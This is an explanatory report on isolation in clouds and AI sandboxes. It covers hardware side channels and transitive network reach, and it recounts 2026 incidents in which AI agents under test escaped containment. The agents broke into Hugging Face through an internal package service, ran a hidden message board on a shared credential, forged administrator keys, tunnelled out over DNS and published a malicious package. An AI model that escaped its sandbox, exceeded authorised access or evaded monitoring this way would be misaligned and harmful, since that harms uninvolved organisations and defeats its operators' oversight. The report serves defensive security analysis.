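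VMScape crossed the boundary between guest and host but did not directly read another customer's virtual machine, so the harm depends on which secrets the VMM holds. In *Re: CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, a message to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2025) quotes Olivier Lambert's explanation of why the Xen hypervisor was unaffected: on KVM, an exit often makes QEMU run immediately on the same core, whereas Xen passes requests to dom0 indirectly, often on a different core. Like QEMU, Firecracker is an ordinary program running on KVM, so its operators should presumably install the Linux fix too.

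### L1TF Reloaded

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues read another guest's memory in a commercial cloud. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines two known weaknesses that providers considered harmless or under control.

The first is L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), which researchers discovered in Intel processors in January 2018. A guest can mark an entry in its own page table as invalid. The processor should then stop translating the address and return nothing, but an affected processor briefly treats the number in the entry as a real machine address. It looks for that address in L1, the core's smallest cache, without consulting the hypervisor's table. In the earlier example, guest B could write "machine page 900" in its page table, mark the entry invalid, and read a byte of `setup.sh` if that byte was in the L1 cache at that moment.

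Switching off the hypervisor's tables would stop this completely but make virtual machines far too slow. Providers instead keep other customers' data out of the L1 cache. The host empties the cache before it runs a guest. If hyperthreading is on, the host also uses core scheduling, which lets two guests share a core's two threads (streams of instructions) only if they trust each other.

But the hypervisor still runs on the same core as the attacker, and its code contains the second weakness. It often checks that a number from a guest is within the bounds of a list, then reads that item. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it briefly reads whatever lies beyond the list. Researchers call this a half-Spectre gadget, because the code fetches a secret but does not transmit it. One of the attacker's threads makes the hypervisor fetch part of page 900 into L1, and the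 other uses L1TF to read it from there before the host can empty the cache. Core scheduling even helped the attacker, because it put the attacker's two virtual processors on the same core.

Hertogh and colleagues rented virtual machines from Google and AWS through ordinary accounts and received no inside information about the hypervisors. On Google's N1 machines, they stole the private key of a web server in a neighbouring virtual machine. The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs and took 14.2 hours on average. In ten further runs on a machine full of deliberately disruptive programs, it succeeded every time and took 15.2 hours on average.

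On AWS's C5 machines, the same technique could read the hypervisor's own data but not other guests' memory. AWS had removed guests' memory from the hypervisor's address space, the set of addresses its code can use, so the technique could not make the hypervisor fetch it. The researchers confirmed this for guests' main memory and registers, but did not check whether fragments of guests' data might remain elsewhere, such as in buffers for disk and network traffic. This is good evidence that the defence stopped this attack, but weaker evidence that no guest data could leak.

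Both providers and the Linux developers removed the faulty code. Google also introduced its own method of keeping sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's normal address space, and paid the researchers more than $150,000. VUSec, the researchers' group, concluded in a summary that customers' data had been at direct risk at Google but not at AWS.

For safety, the researchers used servers that hosted only their own virtual machines. The providers confirmed that their shared servers run the same hardware and software, so the leak would work there too. The experiment does not show how often an attacker could reach a chosen victim. A provider's monitoring may also miss such an attack. AWS and Google knew about the research, which lasted several months, but both said that none of their monitoring systems had detected it.

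### Results from 2026

In August 2026 researchers reported a Spectre attack that let one customer's program on Cloudflare Workers read another's memory. It leaked up to 12 bits a second in the live service, 360 times the rate of a 2021 attack, according to The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* (2026). The researchers controlled both programs and had put the login token they stole in the victim's memory themselves. Cloudflare said it had already dealt with the attack. Workers isolates most customers' programs from each other inside one ordinary process instead of giving each a virtual machine, so the rate does not apply to microVMs.

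The host's page cache, where Linux keeps recently read parts of files in spare memory, can also leak information. If two virtual machines start from the same disk image and one reads part of it, the other can then read that part faster and infer that its neighbour used it. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) tested this in containers, gVisor, Firecracker and ordinary KVM guests, and found that stronger isolation weakened the signal without removing it. Operators can avoid this leak by configuring the VMM to bypass the host's page cache or by giving each tenant a separate image, though either will reduce speed or use more memory.

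Other results concern features meant to manage sharing or protect virtual machines. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) acknowledges a report of leaks through features that measure and limit each program's share of the cache and memory. Theobald's *StackWarp* (2026) describes a way around protections for virtual machines in AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred data from virtual machines designed to be protected from it. That research casts doubt on the claim about the provider's own access.

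A successful experiment proves that a channel exists on the hardware and software tested, but no number of experiments can prove that researchers have found every channel. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these attacks, lists work on caches, memory chips, branch predictors, address translation, power use, and the connection between processors and devices. An attack in one of the listed papers used the cache of address translations to get past defences designed for ordinary caches. Researchers have started to search more systematically. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), for example, tests the boundaries between virtual machines and between programs and the kernel for hardware leaks, but such a search covers only the processors and kinds of leak that its designers included.

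### From a rate to a risk

The harm from a slow leak depends on how much data an attacker needs. At VMScape's 32 bytes a second, leaking a 32-byte encryption key takes one second. Leaking a gigabyte (one billion bytes) takes 31,250,000 seconds, or about a year. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other experiments, assuming that every bit is correct and the attacker already knows where to look. For the 2017 channel, it uses 300,000 bits a second as an example.

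| Channel | Type | Rate | 32-byte key | 4,096-byte script | One gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk, EC2, 2009 | Covert | 0.0005 bits/s | 6 days | 2 years | 500,000 years |
| Cache, EC2, 2009 | Covert | 0.2 bits/s | 21 minutes | 2 days | 1,300 years |
| L1TF Reloaded | Memory read | About 1 byte/s | 32 seconds | 68 minutes | 32 years |
| Cloudflare Workers, 2026 | Memory read | Up to 12 bits/s | 21 seconds | 46 minutes | 21 years |
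| VMScape | Memory read | 32 bytes/s | 1 second | 2 minutes | 1 year |
| Cache, Amazon, 2017 | Covert | 300,000 bits/s | Under 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds | 7 hours |

A provider could therefore truthfully say that nobody could copy a customer's database through a channel like VMScape, even though the channel could leak the database's decryption key in a second. `setup.sh` is small enough to be at risk from all but the slowest of these channels.

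Finding the data usually takes much longer than copying it. In L1TF Reloaded, copying the web server's key took only about 0.4 of the attack's 14.2 hours. Working out where the hypervisor's faulty code would read from took 10.9 hours, finding the victim's virtual machine in the host's memory took 2.6 hours, and finding the web server inside it took 0.3 hours. This gives short-lived tenants some protection, because an agent's microVM that lasts ten minutes will usually be gone before such an attack is ready. But two cooperating agents using a channel of 300,000 bits a second could exchange over 20 megabytes in that time.

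Noise lowers the usable rate. If it flips each bit independently with probability e, the best rate that error correction can achieve is the raw rate multiplied by 1 − H(e), where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

With 5% of bits wrong, about 71% of the raw rate remains, and with 11% wrong, half remains. The rate reaches zero only when half the bits are wrong, because the received bits are then no better than random guesses. This supports Lampson's point about noisy channels and makes adding noise a weak defence against two programs written to communicate with each other.

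The victim of a side channel attack doesn't add error-correcting bits for the attacker, so the attacker has to repeat the measurement and average the results. Halving the random error takes about four times as many measurements. Even a small error rate matters for a key, since a single wrong bit makes it useless. If each byte is correct 98.7% of the time and errors are independent, all 32 bytes of a key will be correct in about 66% of attempts (0.987³² ≈ 0.66).

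Sometimes the attacker can check whether the leaked data is correct. The web server's key in L1TF Reloaded was built from two very large prime numbers, and a number with a mistake in it is almost certainly not prime. This check mattered on Google's machines, where the attack worked even though a defence that Google has not made public caused errors in about half of the leaked bytes at the chosen speed.

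An attacker must also land on the same server as the victim, which reduces the risk further. If the attacker has a 40% chance of doing so, as on EC2 in 2009, and the leak works in 43% of attempts, as for VMScape, a single try succeeds about 17% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different systems. More tries can help less than expected. When Ristenpart and colleagues launched 1,785 virtual machines over 18 days without aiming at any particular target, they landed on only 78 servers, which held 141 of the 1,686 websites they were looking for.

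Cooperating agents can find a partner on the same server much more easily than an attacker can reach a chosen victim, because almost any neighbour will do. Suppose an operator spreads 1,000 agents evenly over 20 servers. Each agent has about a 5% chance of sharing a server with one chosen victim, but it always has 49 neighbours. If all 1,000 agents run the same model with the same goal, any of those neighbours might accept a message.

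### Graphics processors

AI services add another shared part, the graphics processor (GPU), which does the heavy calculation for AI models. A GPU has its own memory, caches and scheduling, so the rules that protect a server's main memory do not automatically apply to it.

Graphics memory, like main memory, has to be wiped between customers. The GPU and its driver have to do this, and also wipe the small, fast memories next to the GPU's cores. If they don't, the next customer's program can read the data the previous one left, without having to time anything. That data could include part of a document that someone gave to a language model.

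One tenant may also be able to change a neighbour's data. Memory chips, including those used for graphics, store each bit as a tiny electric charge. Reading the same row of a chip very rapidly can disturb the rows beside it and flip some of their bits, an attack known as Rowhammer. A flipped bit could corrupt one of the numbers that make up an AI model, so this threatens the part of the memory claim about altering data as well as the part about reading it. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, with some loss of speed or capacity. An attacker also has to get its data next to the victim's, and Hertogh and colleagues note that leaked physical memory addresses can help with this.

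Providers can divide one GPU among several tenants in hardware. NVIDIA's version, called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each tenant a separate share of the cores, cache and memory. This isolates tenants better than taking turns on the whole GPU, but it does not rule out leaks through timing. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) cites an attack from the same year on MIG's divided cache that uses memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory operations have finished. The paper itself is about a timing channel between separate GPUs that use the same server's main memory. Having a whole GPU may therefore not fully isolate a customer from others on the same server.

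The same paper cites attacks on language model services that reuse saved work from earlier requests. A service may answer faster when it has recently processed the same text for someone else, so the response time can reveal something about that person's request. Running users on separate GPUs would not prevent this if the saved work is still shared.

### Defences and their costs

Giving each tenant its own cores, as on Nitro servers, removes leaks through the parts inside a core, including its private caches and branch predictor, but leaves capacity unused. Turning off each core's second thread also reduces capacity. Tenants still share the cache outside the cores, the memory chips, the disks and the hypervisor, which itself needs a core to run on. A stricter form of core scheduling would stop the guest on one thread whenever the hypervisor runs on the other, but Hertogh and colleagues describe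 the slowdown as major. Researchers have also proposed running the hypervisor on separate cores, but have not reported how well this works with more than one virtual machine.

Clearing a cache or branch predictor when a core switches between tenants removes what the previous tenant left there. This adds a delay at every switch where it is done, but the overhead can be modest if the host clears only when necessary. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports a typical overhead of about 1% for the VMScape fix. Clearing at a switch doesn't protect tenants running on the core at the same time, which is how L1TF Reloaded got around it. According to the Linux documentation, the VMScape fix also needs an additional setting on some processors when each core runs two threads.

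Dividing the shared cache between tenants prevents them from pushing out each other's data, but each tenant then has a smaller cache, and some programs run more slowly. Strict division also causes trouble when two programs legitimately need to write to the same data. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (2026) proposes a hardware design to reconcile strict division with shared writes, but a provider cannot add it to processors it already owns. Dividing the cache also does not stop a tenant from measuring delays in the memory chips.

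Coarser clocks make it harder to distinguish a 40-cycle read from a 200-cycle one, but an attacker can often recover the difference by averaging many measurements. Coarser clocks also inconvenience programs that need accurate time. Some attacks need no clock. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* lists a precise attack on the shared cache that uses a different processor feature to tell when its data has left the cache, and *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* cites a similar result for GPUs.

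Keeping guests' memory out of the hypervisor's reach leaves the timing channel in place but limits what an attacker can read through it. Hertogh and colleagues judge the slowdown to be small, and this defence protected AWS's customers from their attack before anyone had discovered the attack. However, engineers have to decide which data is sensitive, and the hypervisor's own data remains exposed. An attacker could use that data to prepare an ordinary escape.

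Customers can protect some of their secrets by running code whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secret values. AMD advises programmers to write code this way, and good encryption software already does. An attacker who observes such code's activity learns less from it. This does not protect against L1TF Reloaded, which reads stored data directly, or against a program that sends data on purpose.

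Ristenpart and colleagues concluded that only avoiding shared machines gave unconditional protection from other customers' virtual machines. They proposed letting customers request servers that host nobody else and pay for the unused space. They calculated that, with good planning, the charge for unused space should never exceed the price of one server for each type of virtual machine. That is a small sum for a large company, but it would be most of the bill for a developer who needs one microVM for ten minutes. The customer also has to trust the control plane to place virtual machines as promised.

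A dedicated server isn't shared with other customers, but several of the same customer's agents can still run on it. To stop two of its own agents from signalling to each other, an operator would have to run them on different servers and then check the network and storage those servers share.

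## What failures in running systems show about networks and shared services

Putting two agents on separate servers does little to isolate them if both can write to the same package service. The best evidence about such connections comes from incidents where a running system failed and someone found the cause. Most of these concern the component claims about the network and about shared services and credentials.

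### What a sandbox can reach through its services

Operators often restrict egress with an allowlist, which names the destinations a sandbox may contact. The only entry may be a package service inside the company. If that service fetches packages from the internet, an agent that can make the service send requests for it can reach the internet too, even though the operator may say that the sandbox has no internet access. This is an example of transitive reach, in which an environment may be able to reach whatever its permitted services can reach. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that the same problem affects any system that runs code behind an allowlist, including the servers companies use to build and test software automatically.

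In this small example, an arrow means that the first system can send requests to the second.

```
sandbox ──> package service ──> internet
                  │
                  └──> credential store ──> control plane
```

The last arrow represents an administrator's password in the credential store. Anyone who can read the store can use the password to log in to the control plane.

The operator wants to keep the sandbox from reaching the internet or the control plane. The sandbox has no direct connection to either, so someone who checked only its own network rules would find nothing wrong. To find the indirect paths, the operator has to list the systems the sandbox can contact, add every system those can contact, and repeat until nothing new appears.

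| Connections from the sandbox | Systems it can now reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | Package service |
| 2 | Internet, credential store |
| 3 | Control plane |

One forbidden path runs from the sandbox through the package service to the internet, and the other runs through the package service and the credential store to the control plane.

An attacker can use a path only if every service along it passes something on. Some services do this by design, such as those that fetch any address a client names. Others do it only after an attacker exploits a flaw, and the operator can't know in advance which services have such flaws. A cautious operator therefore assumes that an attacker can take over any service the sandbox can contact, and asks what would still block each forbidden path.

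A firewall that lets the package service contact only two package registries would help. It would have to be outside the service, because an attacker who controls the service can change any restriction in its settings. The agent might still reach those two registries, so the operator would have to check whether they accept uploads.

A graph of requests also doesn't show one way that sandboxes can communicate. Suppose sandboxes A and B can both contact the package service but not each other. The service never contacts B, so the graph has no path from A to B. But if A can store a file on the service and B can fetch it, data can flow from A to B. The operator needs a second graph that shows where data can go. If 1,000 sandboxes can all write to and read from one service, there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 one-way routes between them.

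### The Hugging Face incident

In its first public statement about the incident, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it ran its tests in a "highly isolated environment". The only network access was for installing packages through an internal service. The tests came from ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. The package service was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. It was supposed to reduce contact with the outside world by supplying packages that containers would otherwise get from public registries.

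The agents took the first forbidden path in the example graph. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used its connection to reach the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through Artifactory. The claim that the environment was isolated from the internet was therefore false, even though the controls blocked direct traffic.

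The container boundary also failed that day, when two agents, including the one that the filter blocked, gained full control of the virtual machine running their containers. OpenAI does not report that either agent broke through the hypervisor. Other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory the day before, and stronger containers alone would probably not have stopped them.

The agents were looking for solutions to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke in using flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. They ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories.

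Transitive reach made this second intrusion worse. The workers that handled uploaded files needed few privileges, but they had access to credentials for other parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Within 13 hours of first running code in one worker, the agents had administrative access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

On 19 July, agents in another test took a path similar to the second forbidden one in the example. They took control of a server that ran Artifactory, gained administrator rights over its cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store. They also created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers, and may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

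An attacker who reaches the control plane can therefore create new connections between systems, so an accurate map of those connections may be out of date within hours. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

### One credential for many agents

The agents left notes for one another in Artifactory using a shared credential that OpenAI had meant for installing packages, and the notes grew into a message board. If each run had had its own credential, with permission only to download, the agents could not have left the notes without finding a security flaw.

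A shared credential also makes it harder to work out who did what. If 1,000 agents use one credential, the service's log may record that somebody with that credential stored a file, but the operator needs other records to identify the agent. Revoking the credential cuts off all 1,000 agents at once, so staff may be reluctant to do it on weak evidence.

In late June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the ordinary credential into an administrator's. After discovering this in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and rebuilt the service. OpenAI notes that the rebuild also cleared the agents' message board, but agents soon set up another. Anyone with access to the network could also read parts of the rebuilt service's storage without a credential.

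That storage caused another failure. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials. Six days later, agents in a separate test, running a different model, found key material that earlier agents had left in the readable storage and used it to make a new administrator credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this episode. Anyone with the signing key can create new credentials until the operator replaces the key, so deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented the failure.

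A shared service can also carry harmful files into other environments. That same month, agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload loaded the image. If one had, it would have run the agents' commands automatically, even if the boundary between its container and the agents' container had been perfect.

### Twelve days to an alert

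OpenAI noticed parts of the problem well before the attack on Hugging Face, as its timeline makes clear.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team sees some forbidden internet access and use of the message board. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning of the research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test but advise that the test need not stop. |
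| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has gained administrator control of Artifactory. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online and resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
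| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack. |

The alert on 19 July came almost twelve days after the agents first reached the internet through the rebuilt service, more than eight days after agents first took confidential data from Hugging Face's systems, and six days after the intrusion ended. It concerned the agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the intrusion at Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its records, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without the alert.

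The alerts of 27 June and 5 July are perhaps more worrying than the later delay. The monitoring worked, and staff correctly linked the June activity to an AI test, but they did not recognize it as a failure of containment. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. A provider that claims to monitor for escapes should be able to show who reads the alerts, what that person knows about the system, and whether they can stop it.

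OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing the details of the incident.

OpenAI changed its repairs considerably after it understood what had happened. In early July, it replaced Artifactory and blocked the flaws it had found, but the new service still sat between the sandboxes and the internet. Agents got through it again in less than two days. Limiting the service's outbound connections to the registries it needed, as GitLab recommends, would have left far fewer places for the agents to reach.

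After 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, initially blocked all outbound traffic from research workloads, and required those workloads to run in microVMs. Staff reinstalled the servers they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the affected cluster, its management system, a database and the storage. They may have rebuilt parts the agents never touched, since an operator who cannot tell how far an attacker got has little choice but to rebuild everything the attacker might have reached.

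### Modal's statement about its own isolation

The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud hosting company. The application accepted requests from anyone. The agents gained full control of the customer's container and launched part of their attack on Hugging Face from it.

OpenAI quotes a statement from Modal that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". This is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which the agents acted inside that customer's own container. But OpenAI presents no evidence from Modal's servers that an outsider could check.

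If the statement is true, the container boundary held against capable agents that had full control inside it. That would modestly support the component claim about host software, but OpenAI does not say how hard the agents tried to break out. The boundary did not protect Hugging Face, because the container could still send traffic to the internet.

### Tests that were not offline

In other AI tests, models reached real systems without escaping. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident at Irregular, a company that tests its models' cyber abilities. Irregular told the models they had no internet access and meant this to be true, but it had misconfigured the environment. It had also given the target of one exercise a made-up name that happened to match a real website's address. The model attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

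A second mistake was therefore enough to turn the first into an attack on an uninvolved organization. The attack required no unknown flaw in the sandbox, and a formally verified hypervisor would also have passed the traffic along. Trying to contact an outside server before the test might have revealed the connection. Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents in the same environment involving other AI developers, whom OpenAI does not name.

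Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models had broken into real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic had wrongly believed the evaluations were offline. In one case, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public registry for the Python programming language, and the package ran on 15 systems. An agent can thus use a registry to run code on computers it never contacts, because users or programs on those computers fetch the package.

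The component claim about the network was false in both companies' cases. The dates suggest how long such a mistake can last. A misconfigured network doesn't cause a crash and may not produce an error message, and a model that finds the internet available may use it.

Tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show why investigators need to know what the operator intended. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but authorized them to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 events in which agents exceeded this authorization, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents broke a rule that no technical control enforced, and AISI has acknowledged that it did not tell them exactly how they could use the internet. The network claim did not fail, because AISI had allowed internet access. AISI noticed unusual data transfers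 three days after the tests began and contained the activity within about an hour.

### The DNS failure of September 2026

By September, OpenAI had replaced live web access in its frontier training with a stored copy of the web. But programs still used the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into numerical addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account of what happened on 20 September.

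An agent was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web filter blocked the request. The environment's DNS server could still reach the internet, and the agent used it to send questions to a chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, the agent sent 18 more, most of which included clues from its task.

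Like the path through Artifactory, this one ran from the sandbox through a permitted service to the internet. The DNS queries carried only small amounts of text, but a program could send `setup.sh` the same way in pieces. No hypervisor or container failed. The component claim about the network was false because OpenAI had filtered web traffic more strictly than DNS traffic.

OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough to proceed, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model could in fact reach the internet, though monitoring did alert a human reviewer. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. This was much faster than in July, but a program can send a file in far less time.

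OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It restricted DNS requests to a limited list and added blocks at two independent layers. OpenAI says either block would have stopped the agent. Training resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI's test agents escaped from virtual machines and attacked the services that were still connected after the company removed web access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that these services measured performance, stored logs and checked identities, and that the agents found flaws in almost all of them. The flaws gave the agents limited internet access.

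These services are hard to remove because an operator needs logs and identity checks for security. It is safer to ensure that an agent gains little by taking one over. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that network and cloud perimeters now cut off the entire training cluster from the internet. In the example graph, this removes the arrow from the package service to the internet, as well as any from the sandbox. Someone still has to administer the cluster and collect the trained model, so an outsider would need to ask what connections remain for those purposes.

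### Cross-tenant flaws in ordinary clouds

Customers of ordinary cloud services depend on shared components in much the same way, as shown by two flaws that outside researchers found in Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2021.

Wiz discovered the first in Cosmos DB, a database service, and named it ChaosDB. Customers could open a notebook, a web page for running code on their data. Wiz's researchers started from a notebook in their own account, reached the service's internal management systems and obtained the keys to other customers' databases. Anyone with those keys could read, change or delete the data. Microsoft disabled the notebook feature within two days of Wiz's report, but this did not cancel keys that someone might already have copied, so it advised thousands of customers to replace theirs.

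Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found the second, Azurescape, in a service that runs customers' containers. They first escaped from their own container through a known flaw in an old version of runc. This put them in a virtual machine that Microsoft had reserved for them, so the hypervisor still separated them from other customers. But the management software then sent their machine a credential that was valid for the whole cluster, which they could have used to run commands in other customers' containers.

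Azurescape is a useful case for anyone comparing sandboxes, because one overly powerful credential made the separate virtual machines irrelevant.

Later flaws worked in similar ways. In 2022 Wiz found that Oracle's cloud did not check whether a customer had permission to attach a disk. In many cases, anyone who knew the identifier of another customer's disk could attach it to their own virtual machine and read it. Disk encryption may not prevent this kind of control plane mistake.

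In 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, the service that many organizations use to sign in to Microsoft's products. An older interface failed to check which organization a certain kind of credential came from, so an attacker could have used a credential from their own test account to act as an administrator in almost any other organization. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report and said it had found no sign of abuse.

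The 2026 attack on Hugging Face exploited flaws in a service with many tenants. Agents uploaded files as ordinary users, took over workers that also handled other people's data, and read private datasets. The agents found the flaws before any outside researcher reported them.

| Failure | Component claims that failed | Was the hypervisor involved? |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB, 2021 | Shared services and credentials; storage | No |
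| Azurescape, 2021 | Host software (container boundary); shared services and credentials | No |
| Oracle disks, 2022 | Storage | No |
| Entra ID, 2025 | Shared services and credentials | No |
| OpenAI's Artifactory, 2026 | Network; shared services and credentials; host software (container boundary) | None reported |
| Hugging Face's systems, 2026 | Shared services and credentials; storage | None reported |
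| Irregular's and Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Network | None reported |
| OpenAI's DNS, 2026 | Network | None reported |

Hypervisors are absent from the last column, but this is weak evidence that they rarely fail, because the cases are not a random sample. A researcher with an ordinary account can look for a missing permission check in a cloud service, whereas a hypervisor escape has usually required rare skills. An attacker who has found an escape also has good reason to keep it secret.

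In several of these cases, the boundaries between virtual machines or containers worked, but the attackers or researchers bypassed them. A provider that offers only its choice of hypervisor as evidence therefore leaves out the components that failed most often in the public record. To assess the claim about `setup.sh`, a customer would also need to know which services can read the file, which credentials give access to those services, and who else holds those credentials.

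### Failures that nobody reports

An incident report can prove that a boundary failed, but only if someone noticed the failure, investigated it and chose to publish. The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. In July, OpenAI said that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, as well as a few accounts during other tests. The Straits Times reported that by late October, after a wider review of its models' activity, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of those incidents may have been minor or recent, but the review probably uncovered old ones that would otherwise have remained unknown.

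Even a careful investigation depends on what the system recorded. With the Entra ID flaw, an attacker could read an organization's data without leaving an entry in that organization's logs. Microsoft's statement that it found no abuse therefore depends on its internal records, which the affected organizations could not examine. OpenAI's statement that no workload loaded the altered container image has a similar limit, although an outside security firm, CrowdStrike, checked key findings from the company's investigation.

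Published incidents also don't reveal how often a boundary holds, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose an operator has run N sandboxes and knows of no escape. Let p be the chance that any one run ends in an escape, and d the chance that the operator notices an escape. If the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − pd)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

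p ≈ 3 / (N × d).

For a million runs, the limit depends heavily on d.

| Share of escapes the operator would notice | Upper limit on escapes per million runs |
|---|---|
| All | 3 |
| One in 10 | 30 |
| One in 100 | 300 |

The operator can count its runs, but a clean record contains no information about d. Estimating d would require staging escapes and counting how many the monitoring catches. OpenAI says it is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work, which could provide some of this information if it published the results.

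The calculation also assumes that runs are similar and independent. A million uneventful runs of an older model are weak evidence about a new model that can find unknown flaws. Runs are not independent if agents can leave each other instructions, because one escape may make many later ones easy.

There is already some reason to doubt that d was close to one at OpenAI. On 22 October, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

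## What outside reviewers and compliance audits examine

METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in systems that OpenAI was already running. Many outside reviews of cloud isolation don't include a search for weaknesses. The reviewer may only read a description of the system or check that staff followed a procedure. Customers then hear that an independent firm has confirmed the provider's security.

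### Design, operation and attack

In a design review, reviewers read documents and interview engineers to judge whether a system would isolate its tenants if the provider built it as described. In an audit of operating effectiveness, auditors inspect settings and sample records, such as approvals for firewall changes, to check whether the provider's stated controls worked throughout a period, often six months or a year. In an adversarial test, skilled testers try to break through the isolation. They need a running system or a faithful copy of one, and they usually get further in the same time if they also have the source code.

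The three kinds of reviewer might have reached different conclusions if they had visited OpenAI a month before its DNS failure of September 2026. A design reviewer with a complete diagram could have noticed that the DNS server had a route to the internet. An auditor checking the control "a filter blocks unapproved web traffic" would have found the filter switched on and working, and reported no problem. A tester inside the sandbox would probably have tried DNS early, because attackers have long used it to smuggle data out.

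Adversarial tests also have gaps, since they cover only the routes the testers tried with the skill and time they had. A test in November wouldn't reveal that a server lacked an important patch from March to May, but an auditor sampling the year's patch records might find out.

The size of an auditor's sample limits what the audit can show. If a control fails 5% of the time, the chance that 25 randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. At 95% confidence, 25 clean records rule out only failure rates above about 11%. That may be good enough for late paperwork, but a single wrong storage permission can expose a customer's files. For automated controls, auditors often check just one case, reasoning that software does the same thing every time. This is reasonable if every server has the same software and settings, which Agache and colleagues found hard to achieve at AWS.

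### NCC Group's review of Nitro

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design of the Nitro System. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, announced the result on 3 May 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the full report, assess seven claims by AWS:

- Employees have no way to log in to the host.
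- The administrative commands that staff use for maintenance cannot reach customers' content on the host.
- Employees have no way to reach content on the server's own disks or on encrypted network disks.
- Employees have no way to read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Every administrative command requires proof of identity and permission.
- AWS logs every use of these commands.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can install code on them directly.

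The seven claims are almost entirely about the provider's own access. The one about signed software also has some bearing on host software. None of the seven is that one customer cannot reach another's files, so someone worried about a malicious neighbour would learn very little from the review.

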